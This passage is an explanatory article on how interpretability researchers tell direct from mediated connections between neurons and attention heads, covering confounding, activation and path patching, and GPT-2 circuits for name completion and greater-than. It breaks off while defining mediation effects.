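# Telling direct from mediated connections between neurons and attention heads

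## What counts as a direct connection in a neural network

A neural network is a program made of many small numerical units, and training sets how strongly each unit influences the others. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the inside of a trained network to work out how it produces its outputs. Researchers often present their results as a diagram in which arrows join the units that matter for some behaviour. An arrow from one unit to another stands for a direct influence, and researchers usually draw it because the two units are active together or because changing one changes the other. Neither observation is enough to show a direct influence, because the influence may pass through a third unit, or a third unit may drive both.

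### Neurons, attention heads and the residual stream

The simplest unit is a neuron. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, whose output is the neuron's activation. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the most basic kind of network, neurons are arranged in layers, and each takes its inputs from the layer before. A neuron in layer 1 can therefore affect a neuron in layer 3 only through layer 2, so the network's structure rules out a direct connection between them.

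Language models are transformers, and their wiring rules out far fewer direct connections. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in a way that makes this clear. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts it into one score, a logit, for each possible next token, and the model turns the logits into probabilities.

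A transformer layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP layer. The MLP layer consists of neurons like those above and works on each token's vector separately. Attention heads move information from one token to another. A head uses the residual stream to compute a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for that token and each one before it. The product of the query with each key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to these weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current token. When a token gets a large weight, researchers say the head attends to it. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs add.

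Neurons, attention heads and MLP layers all count as components here. Researchers call computing from the residual stream "reading" and adding to it "writing". In any pair, the earlier component is the sender and the later one is the receiver.

### Why the wiring does not settle the question

Every component adds its output to a shared sum, the residual stream, and every later component reads from it. Every attention head therefore has a route to every head in every later layer that passes through no other component. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers use as a standard test case, has 12 layers of 12 heads. That makes 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and in each pair the earlier head could alter the later head's queries, keys or values. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) makes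 the same point in causal terms, noting that an influence can bypass any suspected mediator through the residual stream. If a route were enough for a direct connection, all 9,504 pairs would have one, and a diagram of direct connections would not distinguish between them.

Pairs differ in how much of the sender's output reaches the receiver. Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrix with which an earlier layer writes by the matrix with which a later layer reads, and call the product the virtual weights between the two. This product can be zero even though the route exists. Suppose the residual stream has only two entries and the sender adds the vector (3, 0). A receiver that reads only the second entry gets 0, while a receiver that reads 0.6 of the first entry plus 0.8 of the second gets 1.8. Real heads often work in 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger stream, so a sender and a receiver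 can easily have no direction in common.

Virtual weights are fixed once training ends, but the signal passing through them changes with every input. A head may write a large vector on one prompt and almost nothing on the next. It may write at a token that the receiver does not attend to. A component in between may also erase the signal. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads read information from the residual stream and write back its negative, freeing that space for other uses.

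Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, encountered this problem in small MLPs. He treats a network as a structural causal model, which is a graph of variables with an equation that determines each variable from its immediate causes. Intervening on one neuron reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream of it, so this only reproduces the architecture. He instead counts a link only if the target neuron's activation shifts, across a chosen set of inputs, by more than a margin scaled to that neuron, and if the result survives a statistical correction for the number of links tested.

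His results depend heavily on the inputs. In one network trained to sort points in a plane by quadrant, the method found 24, 220, 132 or 38 linked groups of neurons, depending on which quadrant the points came from. This is a toy network, but I see no reason why a larger one should have a single list of connections that holds for every input.

Randomly initialised networks produced a similar number of groups, so a link that passes a size test may not be a result of training.

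A direct connection is the influence of a sender on a receiver that remains, on given inputs, when every component between them is held fixed. A mediated connection reaches the receiver only by changing some component in between, called the mediator. Both definitions depend on which components the researcher chooses to consider. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options, which range from whole layers through heads and single neurons to directions that an auxiliary model has to learn. This choice can change whether a connection counts as direct. Suppose that one head affects a later head only through an MLP layer. The connection is mediated if the researcher considers both heads and MLP layers, but direct if the researcher considers only heads, because the MLP layer is then not held fixed.

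### Structures that look alike in correlations

Suppose that two components, A and C, tend to be active together. A may drive a third component, B, which drives C, forming a chain. B may instead be a common cause that drives both A and C. Or A may drive C both through B and directly.

Suppose A affects C both directly and through B, with B = A + noise and C = B + 0.5A + noise. The two noise terms are independent and stand for everything else that affects B and C. Raising A by one unit raises B by one, which raises C by one, and the direct link raises C by another 0.5. The total effect of A on C is therefore 1.5, of which 0.5 is direct and 1 is mediated by B.

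A researcher who can only observe the network sees none of this. With the direct link, C is 1.5A plus the two noise terms, so its variance is 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25 and its covariance with A is 1.5. The correlation is 1.5/√4.25, or about 0.73. Without the direct link, C is A plus the two noise terms, and the correlation falls to 1/√3, or about 0.58. The researcher can't use this difference to test for a direct link without knowing how much noise there is. If each noise term had a variance of 4/9 instead of 1, the chain without the link would have exactly the same correlation as the one with it, about 0.73.

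A common cause can produce the same variances and correlations as a chain. Let B have variance 2, let A = 0.5B + noise of variance 0.5, and let C = B + noise of variance 1. A has no effect on C, yet all the variances and correlations match those of the plain chain from A to B to C with unit noises. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), no amount of data can distinguish the two. The order of the layers helps, since a component in an earlier layer than A cannot mediate A's influence. But it does not help with an unrecorded common cause, and any two components of a network share at least one candidate, the input. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brain areas. *Identification of interacting neural populations* describes a case in which two areas appear to interact only because each interacts with a third.

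Partial correlation is the usual statistical remedy. The partial correlation of A and C given B is the correlation between the errors left after predicting A and C separately from B with best-fit straight lines. In the example with the direct link, the best predictions are 0.5B for A and 1.25B for C. The errors have variances 0.5 and 1.125 and covariance 0.25, so the partial correlation is 0.25/√(0.5 × 1.125) = 1/3. In the plain chain, C's error is only its own noise, so the partial correlation is 0. It is also 0 for the common cause.

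The partial correlation of 1/3 depends on the noise in C as well as on the direct effect, which is 0.5. If the noise had variance 4, the partial correlation would drop to about 0.17, but the direct effect would still be 0.5. Regressing C on both A and B recovers the 0.5 because the example is linear and B is the only mediator.

Conditioning on B gives a misleading result when B is a shared effect of A and C. Suppose neurons A and C are each on for half of all inputs, independently of each other, and neuron B fires whenever at least one of them is on. Among the inputs on which B fires, C is always on when A is off, but only half the time when A is on. A and C therefore appear to suppress each other, though neither affects the other. The same happens with continuous values. If A and C are independent with variance 1, and B = A + C + independent noise of variance 1, then the correlation of A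 and C is 0, but their partial correlation given B is −1/2.

*Discordant attributes of structural and functional brain connectivity* warns that, in brain networks, partial correlation can create a connection that ordinary correlation would not have shown. The same mistake can occur without calculating a partial correlation, because restricting a sample is also a form of conditioning, as *Biased Exposure–Health Effect Estimates from Selection in Cohort Studies* explains. A researcher who keeps only the prompts that a model answers correctly conditions on the output, which is a shared effect of every component that contributes to it.

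| Structure | Correlation of A and C | Partial correlation given B | Change in C when one raises A by 1 | Same, with B held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: A → B → C | 0.58 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Common cause: A ← B → C | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain with direct link | 0.73 | 1/3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared effect: A → B ← C | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Direct and mediated effects can also cancel. *Direct and Indirect Effects* recounts a standard medical example in which a birth control pill may raise the risk of thrombosis directly and lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also raises the risk. Suppose that in the numerical example C = 0.5A − 0.5B + noise instead. Raising A then leaves C unchanged on average, and the correlation of A and C is 0, but the direct effect is still 0.5 and the partial correlation is still 1/3. A transformer component that erases what an earlier one wrote would produce this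 pattern, so a total effect of zero is poor evidence that two components are unconnected.

### Changing an activation instead of watching it

The last two columns of the table call for an intervention: one sets a component to a chosen value, whatever its inputs would have made it, and lets the rest of the network run on. Neural networks suit this unusually well, because a researcher can read and overwrite every number in them. Mueller and colleagues treat the network's computation as a causal graph from input to output and write the effect of changing a component z as

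IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here x is the input, m is some measure of the output, z₁ is the value z takes on x without intervention, and z₂ is the value that replaces it. The "do" means that z is set to z₂, as opposed to observing inputs on which z already equals z₂. The replacement may be zero, the average of z over many inputs, or the value of z on another input.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component, such as an MLP layer, with its saved activation. If the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component matters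 to the difference between the prompts. Repeating this for each component shows which ones matter to that difference. It does not reveal components that respond equally to both prompts, for instance because both are English sentences about a place, and a different second prompt would give different results.

What a patch shows also depends on its direction. "Noising" copies an activation from a run on an altered prompt into a run on the original, and tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour. "Denoising" copies an activation from the original run into the altered one, and tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize".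 Noising identifies both components. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head alone leaves the neuron without "Peace". In this circuit, "Peace" is directly connected to the neuron, and "Nobel" reaches it through the head.

Patching one component and measuring the change in the output gives that component's total effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching cannot distinguish a chain, where A affects the output through B, from a case where A affects the output directly while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the same signal. To separate them, one has to patch A while holding B at its old value, which is the idea behind path patching. In the worked example, raising A changes C by 1.5 if B is free to respond and by 0.5 if B is held fixed, so the mediated effect is 1. Subtraction fully separates the two effects here because the example is linear. In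 a real transformer, some of the effect can be an interaction that occurs only when both routes change together.

Researchers can look for a direct connection either by intervening to hold the mediators fixed or by recording the mediators and accounting for them statistically. The table shows that these are different operations, even though people describe both as "controlling for B". If B has two causes, conditioning on B creates a statistical relation between them, whereas fixing B by intervention does not. Intervention also handles common causes, because overwriting A removes the influence of whatever normally drives it. The statistical method requires only recordings, which are often all that a neuroscientist has, but it works only if A varies in ways that B does not explain. In a network that computes without noise, there may be no such variation.

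Intervention also has a drawback, because overwriting one activation and freezing others can put the network into a state that no real input would produce. Bleher avoids such states by changing the input until a chosen neuron becomes inactive, then checking which other neurons changed. But the resulting links don't distinguish influence from common cause. In one handcrafted network, they run in both directions between first-layer neurons and a neuron in the layer above, although signals in that network only travel forward. The backward links appear because the same input drives the neurons in both layers. Bleher's links are useful evidence that neurons take part in the same computation, but they are not direct connections in the sense used here.

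### Three questions about one arrow

A statement that A connects directly to C may answer any of three questions, and studies do not always make clear which.

*Does A change C's input?* This depends on the overlap between what A writes and what C reads. Virtual weights and the vector A writes on a given prompt are enough to answer the question.

A can change C's input without changing C's activation. Suppose C is a ReLU neuron whose other inputs sum to −3. If A contributes 2, the sum becomes −1 and the activation is 0, as it would be without A. On another prompt, where the other inputs sum to −1, the same contribution raises the activation from 0 to 1. Attention heads behave similarly. If a head attends to two tokens with equal scores, adding 2 to one score raises that token's weight from 50 to 88 percent. If the token already leads by 10, its weight is above 99.99 percent and adding 2 barely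 changes it.

To test whether the model's output changes through the link from A to C, researchers change only what C receives from A and let C's altered activation run through the rest of the model. Showing that the output depends on both A and C is not enough, because each may contribute by a separate route, with nothing important passing between them. A change in C's activation may also leave the output unchanged, if later components compensate for it or do not use it.

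On a single input to the network, the link can change the output only if it changes C's activation, and it can change C's activation only if it changes C's input. But C's input can change without affecting its activation, and its activation can change without affecting the output, so two studies that measure different things can disagree about an arrow without either being mistaken. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to measure the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, but they also suggest internal measures, such as the activation of a key neuron or the attention a particular head pays to a particular word. Measuring the output is closer to what people usually care about, but it can understate a connection. In one study they cite, backup components made up for about 70 percent of what a disabled component had contributed.

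## Which heads feed which in GPT-2's name-completion circuit

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and worked out which of these heads feed which others. To do this, they introduced path patching, which changes one head's output but lets the change reach only a chosen receiver.

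### The task and its counterfactual prompt

Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. John is the subject of the last clause and Mary is the indirect object, the person who gets the drink. Picking the name that occurs only once solves the task. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates, varying the names, the places, the objects and the order of the first two names. In 99.3 percent of 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one. The mean logit difference between the two names was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

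The counterfactual prompt uses the same template with three unrelated names, for example "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the sentence no longer has a single right completion. Patching with this prompt picks out components that respond to which names occur and where one repeats, but not those that only detect that a name should come next.

A different counterfactual would pick out different components. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the search on the larger GPT-2 Medium. In their example prompt, Matthew and Robert are at school and Robert then gives someone a ring. In the second version, Matthew gives the ring. Both versions repeat a name, so a head that registers only that some name has occurred twice would not show up, but it would if the second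 version used three unrelated names.

### Path patching, run by run

Researchers write "head 7.9" for head 9 in layer 7, counting both from zero. Suppose we want to know whether head 7.9 directly changes the query vector that head 9.9 computes at the last token, "to". The sender is head 7.9, the receiver is that query vector, and the 12 heads of layer 8 lie in between. Testing this connection with path patching takes four runs of the model.

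1. Run the model on the three-name prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save the same outputs.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but overwrite the sender's output with its value from the three-name prompt. Freeze every other head, which means overwriting its output with the value it had on the original prompt. Save the query vector that the model computes for the receiver under these conditions.
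4. Run it on the original prompt once more and overwrite only the receiver's query vector, with the saved value. Everything after the receiver runs as usual. Compare the logit difference with that of the unaltered model.

Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts for each link they tested.

In the third run, freezing the heads of layer 8 stops them from responding to the change in 7.9 and passing their response on to 9.9. Any change in 9.9's query therefore reaches it without passing through another head. The fourth run measures whether that change affects the output, so a link can score zero even though the receiver's input has changed. When the receiver is the output itself, the third run is enough.

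A researcher can also patch several receivers at once, such as the queries of three heads. The algorithm computes each receiver's new input with the other heads frozen, so it leaves out any influence one receiver has on another.

In the third run, the model recomputes the MLP layers and layer normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a component reads it. If head 7.9 changes the MLP in layer 8 and that MLP changes the query of head 9.9, the result counts as part of the direct link. "Direct" in this study therefore means "through no other attention head". Wang and colleagues concentrated on heads because only heads move information between tokens, which the task requires. They also found that removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model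 favoured the wrong name. Some of the circuit's direct links may well run through MLP layers.

### Backwards from the output

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output towards the prompt. They patched each head in turn into the output at the last token, then patched each head into the inputs of the heads they had just found, and repeated this second step.

Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large direct effect on the output. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply. Wang and colleagues call these three the Name Mover heads. They put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name and appear to copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP layer, passed it through a head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top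 five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, against less than 20 percent for an average head. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised the logit difference. These heads, the Negative Name Movers, also attend to names but lower their logits.

The Name Movers have to attend to "Mary" and not to "John", so Wang and colleagues next looked for what sets their queries. Patching into the queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When all four were patched at once, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers named the four S-Inhibition heads because they keep the Name Movers from attending to the subject. The S-Inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51.

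Their output turns out to carry two kinds of information, which name to avoid and which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by ordinary activation patching, replacing the output of all four heads with values from specially built sentences. Values from a sentence with the first two names in swapped positions carry the right name but the wrong position, and they took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Values from a sentence with the same layout but random names left it at 2.45. With both kinds of information inverted, it fell to −3.16. A simple sum fits all the results with a mean error of 7 percent of the original difference:

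logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Position is 1 if correct and −1 if inverted. Name is 1 if correct, 0 if random and −1 if inverted. The Name Movers avoid a place in the sentence more than a particular word.

The S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but carry the position of the first, so some earlier head must have brought that position to the second "John". Patching into the values that the S-Inhibition heads read there identified four heads of two kinds. The Duplicate Token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. The Induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second "John" to the word after the first. Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, they attend to B when A recurs and raise B's logit. In this circuit, their output indicates a position instead. Altering the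 position information in the output of both kinds of head had at least 88 percent of the effect of altering it in the S-Inhibition heads. Altering the name had less than 8 percent, presumably because the S-Inhibition heads can read the name from the second "John" itself.

An Induction head can find the word after the first "John" only if the residual stream at that word encodes that "John" came before it. Patching into the Induction heads' keys at that word identified heads 2.2 and 4.11. These are the Previous Token heads, which attend from each word to the one before it.

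Keys, queries and values need separate tests. The Duplicate Token heads also affect the S-Inhibition heads through the S-Inhibition heads' keys, but with the opposite sign. A diagram with one arrow from each Duplicate Token head to each S-Inhibition head would not show this difference. Patching into the keys also identified three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention patterns are less clear.

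The table shows how much each group matters within the circuit. Wang and colleagues removed a head by replacing its output with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. They removed every head outside the circuit this way, which left the intact circuit with a logit difference of about 3.1, or 87 percent of the full model's.

| Group | Heads | Main direct target | Logit difference without the group |
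|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Keys of Induction heads | 1.31 |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Values of S-Inhibition heads | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Values of S-Inhibition heads | 0.97 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Queries of Name Movers | 0.24 |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Output | 2.11 |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Output | 4.07 |

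These are total effects of whole groups, so they don't measure the strength of any one link. They are consistent with the order of the chain, though, because the position information has to pass through the S-Inhibition heads, and removing those heads leaves almost nothing. Removing the Name Movers does less damage only because eight other heads in the circuit, the Backup Name Movers, take over their function.

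Merullo and colleagues found the same kinds of heads in GPT-2 Medium, except that the negative head, 19.1, helps the model by attending to the repeated name and lowering its logit. Patching into 19.1's queries showed that it depends on mostly different heads than the ordinary Name Movers do. They also report some heads' direct effects on the output in a second task, naming the colour of an object described earlier. Head 15.14 accounted for 28 percent of the logit difference, head 16.15 for 13 percent, and 19.1 for only about 1 percent.

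### Telling a chain from two separate effects

The S-Inhibition heads affect both the output and the Name Movers, which also affect the output. Ordinary patching cannot show whether the S-Inhibition heads act on the output only through the Name Movers or also directly.

Path patching can distinguish direct from mediated influence. If the S-Inhibition heads write directly to the output, patching their direct path to it should have a large effect even with every other head frozen. Wang and colleagues found no such effect for any of the four heads, but patching the same heads into the Name Movers' queries substantially lowered the logit difference. The S-Inhibition heads therefore influence the output at least mostly through the Name Movers.

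The circuit also contains a direct connection, from Name Mover 9.9 to the output. Head 9.9 keeps its large effect on the output when Negative Name Mover 10.7, a later head that pushes the output in the opposite direction, is frozen. Head 9.9 separately affects 10.7, since the output of the Negative Name Movers depends partly on the Name Movers in earlier layers.

### MLP layers as components, and longer routes

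Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, applied path patching to GPT-2 small, treating MLP layers as separate components. Their prompts look like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. The counterfactual prompt replaces 32 with 01. They measured success as the total probability of the valid two-digit years minus that of the invalid ones, which was 81.7 percent for the unaltered model.

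MLP layers 8 to 11 contributed most to performance, but they differed in how much they affected the output directly or through later MLP layers. Patching only the direct route from MLP 8 to the output reduced performance by 14 percent, while patching only its routes through later MLP layers reduced it by 39 percent. The direct and indirect reductions were 28 and 32 percent for MLP 9, and 56 and 16 percent for MLP 10. MLP 11 is the last layer, so it can only affect the output directly.

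Several heads, such as 8.8 and 8.11, feed MLP 8, which feeds the later MLP layers. The rule used in the IOI study would have hidden part of this route by counting all of it as direct.

The number of such routes grows quickly. Even if only MLP layers 9, 10 and 11 can act as mediators, MLP 8 has eight routes to the output, because a route can include or skip each of the three. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) describes a general form of the method in which the researcher chooses any set of paths and the counterfactual input travels only along those.

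Path patching may require a component to have two values in the same run. To measure how much the attention heads of layer 10 contribute through MLP 10, Hanna and colleagues would patch two paths together: from the heads through MLP 10 to the output, and from the heads through MLP 10 and then MLP 11 to the output. MLP 10 receives the heads' counterfactual values. MLP 11 and the output receive the altered result from MLP 10 but the ordinary values from the heads, because the direct routes from the heads are not among the patched paths.

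The same operation can test a whole circuit. Hanna and colleagues sent the 01 prompt along every path outside their proposed circuit and kept the original prompt on the paths inside it. The model still scored 72.7 percent. When they did the reverse, the score fell to −36.6 percent, so the model mostly chose invalid years. This is stronger evidence than a list of important links, because it tests whether those links are enough to produce the right answer when almost everything else in the model pushes it toward wrong ones.

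### Reading a component's output through the output matrix

Direct logit attribution is a quicker way to measure the last link in a route, from a component to the output. The final residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can multiply the part that one component wrote by the output matrix to find how much it adds to each logit. This requires one run and no counterfactual prompt. Hanna and colleagues call the same calculation the "logit lens".

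Direct logit attribution and path patching can disagree for two reasons. One is the layer normalisation just before the output matrix. Suppose the final residual stream has two entries, to which a head contributes (0, 4) and everything else contributes (3, 0). The sum is (3, 4), which has length 5. If we ignore the other details of layer normalisation, the model divides the sum by this length and gets (0.6, 0.8). Attribution assigns the head 0.8 on the second entry and nothing on the first. But if the head's output drops to zero, the normalised vector becomes (1, 0), so the second entry falls by 0.8 and the first rises by 0.4. Path patching shows this rise, which attribution misses, because the model recomputes the normalisation.

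The other reason is that attribution compares a component's output with zero, while path patching compares it with the output on the counterfactual prompt. A head that writes the same vector on both prompts can therefore have a large attribution score but a patching effect of zero.

In the greater-than study, patching and attribution agreed. Hanna and colleagues patched the direct route to the output from each of the three most important neurons in MLP 10 and measured the change in the logits of all the years. The pattern across years was essentially identical to the one from attribution, differing only in magnitude. Patching the ten most important neurons as a group gave the same result as adding up their separate effects. The two methods also agreed for whole heads and MLP layers. This is reassuring about layer normalisation in one small model on one task, but the methods may not agree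 elsewhere.

Both methods measure only a component's direct effect on the output, so their results are easy to misread when the component works mainly through others. Attribution shows the heads in the greater-than circuit raising the logit of the start year itself, 32 in the example, which is a wrong answer. Hanna and colleagues attribute this to the heads passing the start year on to the MLP layers, which then raise the logits of later years. MLP 8, whose effect is mostly indirect, shows a similar pattern and no sign of a greater-than calculation.

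### Which of two heads a neuron works through

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used a related method on single neurons. They studied how pythia-1b, a language model with 16 layers, chooses between singular and plural verbs. After "The guard near the doctors" the model should prefer "is" to "are", and the counterfactual prompt begins "The guards near the doctors". Some head has to carry the subject's number to the last word, where the model predicts the verb. The two main candidates were heads 13.7 and 15.7, and the researchers wanted to know which of them each neuron acts through to affect the prediction.

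They first gave a neuron at an earlier word its value from the counterfactual prompt and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the plural verb. They express this as a share of the move that results from changing the prompt itself, and call it the neuron's sufficiency. Then they repeated the intervention with one head blocked, which means holding at its original value what the head carries from the neuron's position to the last word. The difference is the part of the effect that runs through that head:

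routed sufficiency = sufficiency − sufficiency with the head blocked

If a neuron's sufficiency falls from 10 percent to 3 percent when head 13.7 is blocked, 7 percentage points run through that head. The researchers reverse the procedure for neurons at the last word, which come after the head. They patch the head, then patch it again while restoring the neuron to its original value, and measure how much of the head's effect disappears.

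Path patching in the IOI study blocks every route but one, while this method blocks only one. The two can give different results if the routes interact. This method shows that a neuron's influence passes through the head, but not that the neuron feeds the head directly, because the influence may pass through MLP layers first.

Yao and colleagues applied the method at several points in training to the 32 highest-ranked neurons across three positions in the sentence. The neurons acted through head 15.7 early in training, but most acted through head 13.7 by the end. The importance of the heads, measured as the lower of sufficiency and the harm done by removing the head, shifted in the same direction. Head 15.7 fell from 49 percent at training step 2,000 to 4 percent at the end, while head 13.7 was not among the top five at step 2,000 and finished at 67 percent.

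The model's accuracy on the task was 99.0 percent at step 2,000 and 94.8 percent at the end, so the change was barely visible in its behaviour. Many of the same neurons remained important throughout, so a list of the important neurons would have looked fairly stable while the connections among them were changing.

### States that no prompt produces

All of these methods put the model into states that it would not reach by itself. Suppose a researcher patches S-Inhibition head 8.10 into the Name Movers' queries. Head 8.10 then has the output it would have if no name were repeated, while heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 still have the outputs that go with a repeated "John". No sentence produces this combination, so training has never adjusted the model's response to it. A large effect might therefore reflect how the model behaves in an unusual state rather than how it normally completes sentences. Freezing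 adds to the problem because the frozen heads would have responded to the change.

A careful choice of replacement values limits how far patching takes the model from its normal states. Wang and colleagues found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the outputs' usual average. Values from a matching prompt preserve the grammar and everything else the two prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching from a second prompt partly because it tends to take the model less far from its normal states than removing a component does. Each value is then realistic on its own, but no prompt produces the patched combination.

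One can also reply that the question requires the unnatural combination. Asking what A does to C with B held fixed means asking what happens when A changes and B doesn't respond. In a network that computes without noise, the input determines both, and there may be no input on which A differs and B stays the same. Anyone who wants a direct effect in this sense has to create that state artificially or infer the effect from other data. This reply seems right and explains why the intervention is necessary, but it doesn't show that the model's response is typical of its normal operation.

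Evidence on that has to come from runs without patching, and some exists for the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues ran the model on random tokens repeated in the same order and measured where the heads attended. Of all 144 heads, the two Previous Token heads attended most to the preceding token. Duplicate Token heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the same token, and Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after that copy. Head 0.10, one of the three with less clear patterns, did not pass the test.

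If the circuit relies on detecting repeated names, repeating the right name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the middle of the prompt that mentions the right name again, such as "Mary had a good day." The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent, so the added length did not cause the errors.

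The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. On these prompts, the S-Inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which the original analysis does not cover. The unpatched runs are therefore better evidence for the roles of the head groups and the model's reliance on repetition than for any individual connection between heads. The evidence that 7.9 feeds 9.9 without another head in between still comes from the patched run.

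## When direct and mediated effects do not add up

In the linear example at the start, the direct and mediated effects added up to the total effect, but in a transformer they need not. The first large study to separate them in language models found that they nearly added up for attention heads. Later work shows that this result depended on the prompts. On other prompts, the difference between the total effect and the sum can be larger than either the direct or the mediated effect.

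### Gender bias through GPT-2's heads and neurons

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated single neurons and heads as mediators between a prompt and a biased prediction. In their example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent after "The nurse said that", so the ratio of "he" to "she" was 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

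To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes with "man". To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its "nurse" value. "Direct" here covers every route that avoids the neuron, including routes through hundreds of other components, so it is much broader than a direct connection between two components.

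The neuron experiments used 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. To test attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer. They swapped "she" for "he" and patched the heads' attention weights.

They then compared the effect of patching all heads together with the sum of the heads' separate effects. Across GPT-2 models of several sizes, the two differed by only 0.7 to 11.3 percent. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect. Vig and colleagues proved that they add up exactly if patching the mediator has the same effect whichever of the two prompts the model is given. In their data, the mediator's effects under the two prompts were close on average (a fitted slope of 1.04), though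 individual cases scattered around the fitted line.

Unlike attention heads, neurons had a combined effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. In GPT-2 small, their separate effects summed to 4.0, but patching all of them together had an effect of 112.3. In the largest model, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons work synergistically.

Some of that synergy may come from measuring bias as a ratio of probabilities. Suppose ten neurons contribute equally to the logit difference between "he" and "she", and their contributions add. To multiply the ratio by 93.6, as in the nurse example, they must together raise the logit difference by 4.54. Each neuron alone raises it by 0.454, which multiplies the ratio by 1.57 and counts as an effect of 0.57. The ten separate effects sum to 5.7, against a joint effect of 92.6, although no neuron depends on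 any other. The distortion is much smaller when the total effect is small. In the head experiments on GPT-2 small, the total effect was 0.25, and by the same calculation the separate effects would sum to about a tenth less than the joint effect.

### Four runs and an interaction term

Vaidvanathan and colleagues use four runs of the model to separate the parts of an effect. Let a be the original prompt, a′ the counterfactual prompt, M the component under study, and Y the output measure, such as the logit difference.

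- Y(a) is the result on the original prompt with nothing patched.
- Y(a′) is the result on the counterfactual prompt with nothing patched.
- Y(a, M(a′)) is the result on the original prompt when M has its counterfactual value. This is the noising run.
- Y(a′, M(a)) is the result on the counterfactual prompt when M has its original value. This is the denoising run.

The total effect is Y(a) − Y(a′). The other quantities are:

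pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

pure direct effect: PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)

natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

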